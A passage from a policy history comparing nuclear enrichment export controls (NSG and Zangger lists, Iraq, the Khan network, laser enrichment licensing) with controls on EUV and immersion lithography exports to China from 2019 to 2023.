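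Stewart thinks that if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling the items Pakistan and Iraq wanted. A forum would certainly have saved time, but it might not have produced a control list, because the guidelines required unanimous consent for any change and West Germany saw no problem with its controls. In November 1979 Carter's special envoy on proliferation, Gerard Smith, asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a harder line on Pakistan, and reported "little enthusiasm".

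### Iraq and the obsolete method

Iraq turned to enrichment after Israeli aircraft destroyed its nearly complete French-built reactor in June 1981. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the Iraqi weapons effort, told United Nations inspectors that the attack prompted the secret programme. He had an interest in blaming Israel, but the timing is consistent with his account. An article in the Middle East Policy Council's journal reports that Iraqi scientists began working on both diffusion and electromagnetic separation in 1982. In 1987 they gave up on diffusion and produced laboratory quantities of low-enriched uranium by the electromagnetic method.

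This was the Manhattan Project's method, which Kistemaker had copied in the Netherlands. The United States had abandoned it soon after the war because other methods were cheaper. Much of the technical record had been public for decades, and the NSG guidelines on transferring technology expressly excluded public information. American and Soviet officials assumed no country would now choose such an outdated process for a bomb. Intelligence agencies also believed they would notice a plant of that size and power consumption early.

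Their reasoning was based on cost. A company selling reactor fuel has to keep the cost of each kilogram low, but a government that wants enough material for a few weapons can use a method too expensive for a fuel company. The technology attracted Iraq partly because nuclear suppliers were not controlling it.

The general line in the trigger list nominally covered equipment specially made for electromagnetic separation, but Iraq's purchases show that a control on finished equipment does little against a country that can buy the parts and assemble them. According to the NSG's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), an unnamed member of the NPT had acquired dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list.

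Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the United Nations made inspection a condition of the ceasefire. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that Iraq had devoted equipment and staff worth $5 billion to $10 billion to it since 1981. They put its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, about as many people as had built and run K-25. They judged that the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb. Inspectors also found European centrifuge technology, so Iraq had been pursuing a controlled route alongside the neglected one.

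The estimate of 18 to 30 months assumes that the plant would have performed as planned. Iraq had only begun industrial-scale startup when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and wartime experience at Oak Ridge suggests that such plants are hard to run reliably. But even if the estimate is off by a few years, the war halted the programme, not export controls, and inspectors then found and dismantled much of what was left. Iraq took about five years to get first output from the old method and never reached volume output.

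### Repairing the lists

The Zangger Committee had kept meeting while the NSG did not. In December 1978 it added heavy water plants and a few items of enrichment equipment to its list. In 1981 Britain proposed adding centrifuge components, arguing that the committee had a wider membership than the NSG and that developing countries were less likely to see it as a cartel. The committee added detailed centrifuge entries in February 1984 and gaseous diffusion equipment in February 1990.

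The Zangger Committee could not solve the dual-use problem because its task was to interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", which does not cover products with ordinary industrial uses. The NSG could go further because it had no such mandate, but it left its own list as published in 1978.

The full NSG did not meet again until March 1991, in The Hague. Its members set up a working group on dual-use items, which met four times in nine months and had a text ready by early 1992. The members adopted it in Warsaw on 3 April. A British parliamentary answer in Hansard (1992) records that 27 countries had agreed on the guidelines and the list, and intended to apply them by the end of the year. They also agreed to tell one another when they refused a licence, and not to approve a similar sale without first consulting the government that had refused. This dealt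 with the problem Britain had met in 1978, when a buyer refused in one country could go to another.

Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group, said that the Gulf War had given the initiative the support it needed but that suppliers had known about the dual-use problem long before. The timing supports his account. The list took nine months to write after a fourteen-year delay, so technical difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. France had also changed its position, and by March 1991 it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. It joined the NPT in August 1992. The Warsaw meeting made those safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

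In April 1994 the Zangger Committee made the largest expansion of its enrichment section up to then. It updated the existing entries and added detailed lists for electromagnetic, laser, chemical and aerodynamic methods (including the jet nozzle and the vortex). The table gives the list lag for each of the four main routes in two ways. The first is the number of years from when the route was known to work to when a suppliers' list named equipment for it. The second runs from the same starting year to when the Zangger list had a detailed entry for the route.

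| Route | Known to work | Named on a list | Lag | Detailed entry | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1945 | 1978 | 33 years | 1990 | 45 years |
| Gas centrifuge | 1960 | 1978 | 18 years | 1984 | 24 years |
| Electromagnetic | 1945 | 1994 | 49 years | 1994 | 49 years |
| Laser | mid-1970s, in laboratories | 1994 | about 20 years | 1994 | about 20 years |

These figures make regulators look slower than they were, because suppliers had no common list before 1974. Counting from that year, regulators took four years to name diffusion and centrifuges and twenty to name electromagnetic separation. The 1992 dual-use list may have covered some equipment for the last two routes a little earlier. Regulators arguably moved early only on laser enrichment, since nobody was using it commercially in 1994.

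Responses to actual alarms were faster but still took years. Detailed centrifuge entries came eight years after Britain's first warning about Pakistan, and electromagnetic entries came three years after inspectors found the Iraqi plant. Dual-use controls came sixteen years after the same British warning, and by then Pakistan could make its own inverters.

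## What the enrichment record shows, 1994 to 2026

The control lists that suppliers completed in 1994 applied only to governments that had agreed to follow them. Pakistan had not, and A. Q. Khan, who ran its enrichment programme, had been selling centrifuge technology abroad since the late 1980s. In a chapter of Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp lists Khan's customers as Libya, Iran, North Korea and possibly China, which already had its own simple centrifuges. Khan also made offers to Iraq and Syria.

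### Khan's customers

The public learned of the Iranian, North Korean and Libyan programmes, and of Khan's network, between 2002 and 2004, according to the Wilson Center. Press reports suggest that intelligence agencies had found Iran's programme by January 1991, within about six years of its start. They missed Libya's for about 16 years.

Libya bought everything Khan had to sell and could not make it work. When Muammar al-Qaddafi gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates, according to Hymans (2012) in *Botching the Bomb*. Iran did build an enrichment industry, but by Hymans's count it worked for 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20 percent, which is still below weapon grade.

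North Korea already had plutonium and added centrifuges later. According to MIT News, Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a security consultant, found signs that the country may have avoided import restrictions by making the equipment itself. If they are right, North Korea relied heavily on foreign suppliers for centrifuge equipment for some years and then much less, as Pakistan had for inverters.

### Controls without a list

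The United Nations Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to control exports of technology used to make weapons of mass destruction. Until then, states outside the suppliers' groups had few duties of this kind. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later tied enrichment sales to the resolution. Under guidelines that the IAEA (2011) published, a country must have reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls before it can buy enrichment technology. Such a report is weak evidence because the government is assessing itself, but suppliers can easily identify a buyer that has not sent one.

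Many governments also adopted catch-all controls, which bar exporters from selling any product, listed or not, if there is reason to believe it will help a weapons programme. In principle this removes the list lag. With such a rule, Britain could have stopped a suspicious inverter order in 1976 without first writing a new control.

Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's collection identifies two conditions that catch-all rules depend on. Officials have to know that the programme exists, and often they haven't known. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, 34 years later. Enough governments also have to agree that the buyer wants weapons, which is hard to establish when the same plant can make reactor fuel. A catch-all rule therefore doesn't remove the delay, because officials now spend the time they once spent writing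 a list entry on finding the programme and persuading one another that it is meant for weapons.

### Kemp's survey

Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who had advised the State Department, published his case against relying on such controls in 2014. He argued that the requirements for building a basic centrifuge have hardly changed since the 1960s, while most countries' engineering skills have improved a great deal and tools that were state of the art in the 1950s have become ordinary. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier "slowly disappeared" in the 1970s and 1980s.

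Kemp's evidence is a history of the countries that tried to acquire centrifuges, compiled partly from interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. The totals differ slightly between sources. The abstract of his article refers to twenty countries, and his chapter gives twenty that acquired centrifuges, fourteen of them without foreign help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports thirteen of twenty in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. MIT News and Nextgov both refer to 21 programmes, perhaps because Kemp studied one that never succeeded. On any of these counts, about two-thirds of the countries succeeded without foreign help. Seventeen of the twenty started with simple machines that export controls could not effectively restrict.

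Countries working alone took 25 months on average to develop a basic centrifuge that was ready for mass production, and most took between one and three years. The slowest, Australia, took almost six years, with a staff that never exceeded six. These times exclude making the machines in quantity and running them together as a plant, so they are closer to the time needed for first output than for volume output.

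Kemp also writes that nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade of the secrecy agreement of 1960 and 1961. That number seems to include the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which had the technology or were developing it when the agreement began. The other four would be Israel, France, China and Australia, which all started between about 1960 and 1965. Secrecy therefore failed within a few years if measured by first output, though it held for much longer if measured by volume output. Kemp attributes the failure to timing, because the American government released research before it classified the subject, and most of the later programmes started from that research.

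He also thinks people overrate Khan. The design Khan took from the Dutch plant was advanced and hard to make, his information was incomplete, and Pakistan would probably have moved faster by developing something simpler. Khan's customers had the same problems. Of all the countries that received foreign help, only South Africa and Iraq seem to have gained much time from it, and in both cases the help came from experienced German engineers.

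If that is right, shutting down the black market could make enrichment programmes harder to detect. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all started their own programmes before they turned to foreign suppliers, and their purchases gave intelligence agencies something to follow. Kemp worries that a government with nobody to buy from would carry on alone and stay hidden. The worry is reasonable but hard to check, because any programmes that would confirm it remain undetected.

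### From supply to motives

Kemp judged the record mixed for other methods of stopping a programme once governments had found it. Israel's 2007 air strike on a Syrian reactor ended that programme because Syria depended on North Korea and could not rebuild, but Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor backfired. Pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on the United States for their security, but failed with Pakistan and Iran.

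Iran has since become a larger test of the use of force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Iran Watch reports that many of the centrifuges there were presumed destroyed. It also reports that the IAEA had not been allowed to monitor Iranian centrifuge production since early 2021, so Iran may have had uncounted machines in storage. Nephew (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options*, notes that the programme took most of twenty years to build and asks whether Iran would rebuild it in the same form. In 2026 an analyst at RUSI, a London defence think tank, told Bloomberg that nobody had published a credible assessment of the damage and that Iran's technical knowledge had survived. By Kemp's argument, a country that has learned to make such equipment can replace what the strikes destroyed.

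Kemp was no more hopeful about schemes to make national enrichment unnecessary. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed limiting the right to build enrichment and reprocessing plants, and in 2005 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed putting the fuel cycle under multinational ownership. Kemp objected that a host government could seize a shared plant, and that taking part in one might give a country a respectable reason to do centrifuge research or help it buy better machines than it could make.

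That left governments' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. Kemp would have other countries try to reduce the military threats that lead some governments to want them. To deter leaders who want them for prestige, he would strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons until a leader who sought them could expect "to be vilified, instead of worshipped", and he cites chemical weapons as a precedent. His best evidence is that most countries capable of enriching uranium for a bomb, including Sweden and Italy, never built one. Jenkins makes a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his count in 2014, only nine countries were known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining it, and seven of them had given it up by choice or persuasion.

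### What the survey leaves open

All twenty countries in this count succeeded. Foreign help was not essential to fourteen of them, but the count doesn't show how many other countries would have failed without it. Many of the fourteen were rich and industrial. Australia, Sweden, Italy, Japan and France had engineers and machine shops in the 1960s and 1970s that most countries lacked, and China and India had large scientific establishments. Kemp's conclusion that the basic centrifuge is now within reach of "nearly all states" may be correct, but few of the poorest countries have tried to build one, and for them the conclusion rests on an argument about how much they have caught up.

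Other specialists interpret the central cases differently. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, states in its abstract that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges without foreign procurement. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had programmes before help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. Both sides agree that these countries bought abroad, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had not, and counting programmes cannot settle that.

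The number of countries that enrich uranium is still small. Acton counted fourteen states with enrichment plants in the mid-2010s, while about 110 had some ability to make the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use. Three of the fourteen (Iran, Pakistan and North Korea) used centrifuges derived from technology stolen from Urenco, and Brazil and India may have done so as well. Even the United States and France, despite long nuclear experience, run Urenco machines under "black box" terms that withhold the design from them. Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, still calls the difficulty of enrichment and reprocessing a major obstacle to proliferation.

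Cost is part of the explanation. Acton estimates that enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars. Kemp gives a much lower figure, but it covers only the centrifuges, and he allows that buildings, piping and control systems might cost more than the machines. Another reason is that a country that only wants reactor fuel can buy it. The small number of enrichment plants therefore need not mean that few countries could build one. Some governments had the ability but saw no reason to use it, which fits Kemp's emphasis on motives as well as Acton's on cost.

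Kemp did not want to abolish controls. He accepted that they slow a programme, because a country that cannot buy parts has to develop them and fix their faults. Controls also make high-performance centrifuges harder to build, and they still help to block routes to a bomb that do not use centrifuges. Urenco and Russia can undercut any fuel company that has only poor centrifuges, but a weapons programme does not have to compete on price. Export controls on centrifuges have therefore protected the commercial market much better than they have prevented small military programmes.

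### Programmes that failed from within

Hymans found that countries seeking the bomb took longer to get it after 1970, even though a centrifuge that was much easier to build should have sped them up. Seven countries started dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started projects between 1970 and 2012, three succeeded, after about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's project was undecided. These figures include projects that used plutonium, so they do not measure enrichment alone.

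Hymans, a political scientist, attributes most of the slowdown to management. Early projects were mostly in states whose professional civil services gave scientists a good deal of freedom. Later ones were mostly in states whose rulers drove scientists with threats and rewards, and whose officials learned to avoid responsibility. In his view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers expanded the control lists and began to enforce them, and by then the slowdown had lasted at least twenty years.

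Iraq is Hymans's main example. After 1981 its programme made progress for some years under Jafar Dhia Jafar. Then Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. He set impossible deadlines, made teams duplicate one another's work and kept changing the technical plan. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed machine broke on its first test. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2013 review of Hymans's book, Kamel also abruptly dropped the electromagnetic method in favour of centrifuges and relied on black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny.

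This account conflicts with Davis and Kay's view that Iraq was close to having enough material for a bomb. Hymans thinks Iraq had the equipment to build one within a couple of years but no longer had staff who could do it. He puts its spending at $1 billion, a fraction of Davis and Kay's estimate. The outcome he reports is more telling than the spending, since Iraq had produced no weapon-grade uranium after ten years. That makes it less likely that the 1991 war interrupted a programme that was about to succeed.

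Hymans's theory struggles to explain some of the successes. The Soviet Union and China built bombs under rulers who jailed and killed their own officials, which he explains by arguing that Soviet-style communism was a bureaucratic system that happened to be good at large scientific projects. With only 17 cases, a theory that can reclassify its exceptions is hard to refute. North Korea is another problem for the theory. In 2012 Hymans wrote that its first test had essentially fizzled and its second had not worked properly, but in 2017 it set off a far more powerful device. The countries that began after 1970 were also poorer and worse governed than the earlier ones, and at the same time they faced a treaty and suppliers who were gradually becoming less willing to sell.

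His scepticism has held up better on Iran. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and later forecasts moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Iran still had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked in 2025. At Kemp's average pace for a country working alone, Iran would have had a usable centrifuge in about two years, but it took roughly twenty years to build up its programme. Khan's difficult design, political interference, export controls and sabotage could each explain some of the difference, but nobody has found a convincing way to tell how much each contributed.

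Bad management and export controls probably reinforce each other. A well-run team that cannot buy a part will usually learn to make it, whereas a badly run one will keep looking for a supplier. Kemp says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own institutions, but he allows that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls seem to have delayed the weakest programmes most, and those were the least likely to succeed even without controls.

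### A route that worked and did not pay

Laser enrichment shows how long a known alternative can go unused. The United States worked on it for 27 years and spent more than $2 billion before USEC, a private company that the government had created to run American enrichment, abandoned the programme in 1999. USEC also had a partnership with Silex Systems, an Australian firm with its own laser process, but decided in 2003 that this process was also too expensive and turned to centrifuges. General Electric bought the rights to the Silex process in 2006 and moved them into a joint venture with Hitachi. The venture applied in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial plant.

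The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a laser enrichment plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, in September 2012, but it was never built. *SILEX*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, attributes this to low uranium prices. The licence ended in January 2021, while General Electric and Hitachi were transferring the project company, Global Laser Enrichment, to Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*.

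Export controls had little to do with laser enrichment's failure to reach production. The United States had the most nuclear experience in the world, and no foreign government was denying it equipment. Laser enrichment worked in laboratories by the mid-1970s, but a commercial plant had to be cheaper than the centrifuge, which was already in use and kept improving. Cost matters less to a government that wants weapons, but Iran also worked on laser enrichment before 2004, with foreign help, and that work did not lead to a production plant.

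Two policy changes revived the project. The US Department of Energy offered Global Laser Enrichment its stockpile of depleted uranium, the leftovers from earlier enrichment, which still contain some uranium-235 but not enough to be worth processing in centrifuges. The United States also decided to stop buying Russian uranium, and the last waivers end on 1 January 2028. The company finished a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied that June for a licence to build at Paducah, Kentucky, where much of the stockpile is.

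The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026, after 16 months. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* reports that earlier reviews of enrichment plants took twice as long. The NRC (2026) called the plant the world's first of its kind, which is true only because nobody built the one it licensed in 2012. According to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026), the project will cost $1.76 billion, and the licensed capacity equals 47 percent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025. The company hopes to start production in 2030, but its owners have not yet made a final investment decision, the stage at which the 2012 project stopped. If production starts on schedule, laser enrichment will have taken more than fifty years to get from the laboratory to the market.

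### The argument over licensing it

Critics worry that a successful plant would help the technology spread. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, explains that laser plants should be smaller than centrifuge plants and use less electricity, which could make them harder for inspectors and satellites to detect. Many of the components are also sold to customers in medicine, research and manufacturing. But NTI expects a secret laser programme to remain difficult, because it takes rare expertise and high-powered lasers that many states would struggle to obtain. CSIS adds that outsiders have been able to verify little of what the company says about efficiency.

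In 2012, Acton found the balance of costs and benefits hard to judge. A profitable American plant might encourage other countries to develop their own, and foreign governments might try to steal the details. But if Washington had refused the licence, Silex Systems might have taken its process to another country. Acton objected that the government never tried to weigh these costs and benefits. The NRC held that its only nonproliferation responsibility was to check how the company handled classified information. It left the rest to the executive branch, which ignored it. The only assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail came from GE Hitachi, the applicant. That assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

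Carter's policy on reprocessing offered a different model, which Acton calls "desist and discourage". Nobody in government seems to have considered it seriously for lasers. After the company applied for the Paducah licence, CSIS was still asking for a public assessment of the proliferation risk, new inspection methods, and tighter licensing of lasers and optics. Suppliers' control lists already cover laser enrichment equipment itself, so the tighter licensing would mostly affect trade in dual-use items.

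## EUV becomes the control point, 1997 to 2023

EUV lithography, like laser enrichment, spent decades in development while an older method kept improving and made it look unnecessary. American and Japanese researchers began exploring the optics in the 1980s, but the first electronic products with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. By then all but one company had stopped trying to build the machines.

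### An American consortium and a Dutch member

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reconstructs the history. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT presented early results in 1986, his audience doubted that he had formed an image. American laboratories took up the idea, and the Department of Energy paid for a national programme from 1994 until budget cuts ended the funding. The chipmaker Intel then paid to keep the research team together.

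In 1997 Intel led a group of companies in forming EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million to the national laboratories and gained the rights to the resulting EUV technology. The investment was a gamble, because that year a task force at SEMATECH, an American industry research body, ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams.

The consortium also needed a company to build the machines. Canon and Nikon of Japan led world sales in the mid-1990s, but American chipmakers were competing hard with Japanese ones, and the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese suppliers. Intel pushed for ASML instead, over the objections of officials who did not want publicly funded technology to go abroad. ASML joined in 1999. In return it promised to build a factory in the United States, to buy 55 percent of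 the parts for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share the results of its European research programme. In 2001 it bought the last American maker of lithography machines.

The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that keeping out the Japanese suppliers had prevented "a robust competitive environment". The exclusion was meant to protect American technology, but it helped to leave a single foreign company selling it. It was only part of the reason, because Canon and Nikon continued to work on EUV in a Japanese programme, which began closer technical exchanges with the American one in 2001.

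### Why the rivals dropped out

Canon and Nikon divided their investment among several technologies, with Canon funding X-rays until 2001 and Nikon funding electron beams until 2005. ASML dropped its own electron-beam project in early 2001 to concentrate on EUV. Continued improvements to DUV made EUV less urgent, and in 2005 one conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

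ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. In 2007 Nikon reported that it would ship two machines of its own to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. In 2001 the makers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for a machine, but the preproduction model that ASML shipped in 2010 cost $120 million. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

ASML was short of cash too. In 2012 its largest customers agreed to pay for further development in exchange for shares, with Intel committing $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. ASML then offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, a San Diego maker of light sources, because the light source was the last major technical obstacle. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013. Volume chip production with these machines began in 2019, thirteen years after the first prototypes.

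ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of the EUV machine itself. Some 5,000 suppliers provide its 100,000 parts. Zeiss, a German optics company that had been ASML's partner in the European programme, supplies all the mirrors, and another German company, TRUMPF, makes the laser. According to CSET, the mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be no more than a millimetre high. A country that wants to build its own EUV machine therefore has to replace Zeiss and many other suppliers as well as ASML, unless it can buy their parts.

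### The refusal of 2019

To keep EUV machines from China, the United States had to persuade one government, which then had to watch one company, whereas Britain had to approach eleven governments in 1978 to keep inverters from Pakistan. EUV machines are also hard to smuggle, since each weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET policy brief, found no precedent for anyone diverting chipmaking equipment within China. The machines fill rooms and break easily, and the seller's staff usually help to install them.

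In November 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China. Khan describes the decision as a refusal to renew an export licence. ASML already needed a licence, so the government needed no new rule. The refusal probably cost ASML little at first, since according to CSET the company had about two years of unfilled orders and could sell the machine to someone else.

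Khan wrote that the refusal limited Chinese factories to the 7 nm node. He estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine and might never manage it, though he added that "a surprise is possible". CSET saw "little chance" of a Chinese machine in the foreseeable future. It reasoned that Nikon and Canon would have built EUV machines if they had been able to, because the machines would have earned them billions.

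That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because Nikon left over rising costs, and a company that has to make a profit may drop a machine that a government would keep paying for. Officials had made a similar mistake about Iraq's choice of enrichment method. CSET's stronger argument was that Nikon and Canon had decades of experience in lithography and Chinese companies had almost none.

### Lithography alone, or everything

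Khan set out three ways to slow China's construction of chip factories. The first was to control only lithography machines, both EUV and the older immersion DUV. This needed cooperation from just the Netherlands and Japan, and it was precise, because each generation of lithography machine serves a known range of nodes. A factory that could not get the right machine would not buy the other equipment for that production line. The weakness was that the Dutch government might not agree to strict controls.

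In that case the United States and Japan could control other chipmaking equipment, such as etching and inspection machines. Khan expected these controls to be more complicated, because many of the machines are used for several nodes, and not to last as long, because China's prospects were better in equipment other than lithography.

The third option was to control both. Khan's main argument for it was that if the allies controlled only lithography, China could put billions of dollars a year into that one problem and, if it succeeded, import everything else. Restricting American products would also make it easier to ask the Dutch and Japanese to restrict theirs.

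Any of the options needed a threshold, and Khan compared four.

| Nodes denied to China | Equipment that matters most | Cost of the best chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment purchases at stake, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Immersion DUV | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion DUV, tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
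| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm and below | EUV | Less than 2 times | None |

The 2019 refusal corresponds to the bottom row. It cost the equipment industry almost nothing, but on these figures China could still make chips for less than twice the cost of the best ones. Khan called this threshold a fallback and thought 28 nm or 16 nm would be more effective over time. But the penalty grows as leading chipmakers move to newer nodes that need EUV, so a lasting EUV ban does more harm each year.

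### The American rule of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended controls on China far beyond EUV. The rule took effect in stages from 7 October 2022 and had three main parts for chip manufacturing.

It added some chipmaking machines to the control list, mostly ones that deposit thin layers of metal on a wafer, but no lithography machines. No American company made EUV or immersion scanners, and the companies that did were in the Netherlands and Japan.

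The second part controlled end use. Exporters needed a licence to send anything under American jurisdiction, listed or not, to a factory in China if they knew the factory made advanced chips or did not know whether it could. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, give the thresholds as processor chips at 16 nm or below, working-memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, and storage chips (NAND) with at least 128 layers.

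The third part required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping such factories, even if the goods involved were entirely foreign. Officials would normally refuse licences under the end-use and support rules, but would judge applications case by case if the factory belonged to a company from America or a friendly country, an exemption Khan had proposed.

The end-use rule was the part based most fully on capability. It applied whatever method a factory used, including multipatterning, nanoimprint and anything invented later. But like the catch-all controls on nuclear exports, it depended on what exporters knew about their customers. Companies asked the bureau to publish a list of the factories covered, because two exporters might reach different conclusions about the same customer. The bureau replied in 2023 that it would add companies to its list of restricted buyers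 as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete and exporters would still have to check for themselves.

The United States had acted alone. Governments usually coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996. IAPS points out that the arrangement works by consensus and that Russia is a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had the same difficulty with unanimity in the 1970s. After the rule came out, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

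### The measures of 2023

Japan issued its measures on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven deposition items and only four lithography items among the 23 additions. The rules apply to exports to every country, but exporters can get broad licences for sales to friendly countries. For China they need a separate licence for each sale, or one limited to an existing customer.

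The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March and published the order on 30 June, with effect from 1 September. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) describes the step as "country-neutral" and gives national security as the reason. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), requires a licence for exports outside the European Union. Besides scanners, it covers some deposition machines and the protective membranes used over EUV masks. The government expected about 20 licence applications a year, from very few companies.

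The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect on 17 November, then added immersion scanners to the US control list. All three governments set the resolution threshold at 45 nm for machines using light with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer, but they differed on overlay accuracy.

| Country | Resolution limit | Overlay limit | Destinations | In force |
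|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 45 nm or finer | None | All countries, with stricter licensing for China | 23 July 2023 |
| Netherlands | 45 nm or finer | 1.50 nm or less | All countries outside the EU | 1 September 2023 |
| United States | 45 nm or finer | 2.4 nm or less | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | 17 November 2023 |

The 45 nm limit looks like a pure test of performance, but it neatly separates two kinds of machine. Regulators calculate resolution with the Rayleigh formula and fix k at 0.25. An immersion scanner with light of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35 comes out at about 36 nm:

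0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36

A dry scanner using the same light has a numerical aperture of at most 1, so it cannot resolve features smaller than about 48 nm. The rule therefore covers the leading immersion machines but no dry ones.

The formula also describes a single exposure, so it does not measure what a factory can achieve with multipatterning. Overlay matters more for multipatterning, because the separate printing steps have to line up very closely. On paper, Japan had the strictest rule, since it controlled immersion scanners regardless of accuracy, while the Dutch rule left out the less accurate ones.

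The American government tried to close that gap itself. Its export rules normally apply to a foreign machine only if American parts make up more than a minimum share of its value. For scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nm, the 2023 rule cut that minimum to zero if the machine was going to a factory making advanced chips. A single American part was enough to require an American licence, unless the exporting country had put the same machines on its own export control list. The Netherlands added them to its list in September 2024, in an order published in Staatscourant (2024).

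### What depended on the route

According to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the Japanese rules define equipment by "either usage of a specific technology or performance beyond a specific threshold". The American and Dutch lists also use both kinds of definition. Their entries for EUV machines and accessories are tied to that specific technology. Their entries for immersion scanners set a performance threshold, but only for machines that print with light or X-rays. Only the American end-use rule applies regardless of the method.

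Rules based on performance can cover more equipment than regulators intend. The 2022 list included machines "capable of" depositing certain metals, and one commenter noted that factories had used some of these machines for more than two decades to make chips at 90 nm and above. In 2023 the bureau changed much of this wording to "designed for" or "designed to". The new wording resembles "especially designed or prepared" in the 1974 nuclear trigger list, but the newer entries are easier to apply because they describe in detail what the machine does.

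Foreign competition can also end controls on a machine. The United States dropped its controls on one class of etching machines in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply them. It restored controls in 2023 on more precise etching machines that only Wassenaar members made.

EUV scanners, nanoimprint tools and electron-beam writers were all on the American control list before the 2023 rule. Nanoimprint tools had their own entry and needed a licence if they could produce features of 45 nm or less. Electron-beam writers draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask, which is too slow for mass production, but Khan thought they could supply small numbers of chips for military use. He recommended keeping controls on both methods and warned that nanoimprint, then in limited use for chips, might become suitable for high-volume production. Regulators had listed these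 two alternatives while they were still niche methods, whereas electromagnetic enrichment had no entry of its own for 49 years.

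## Printing advanced chips on older machines, 2020 to 2026

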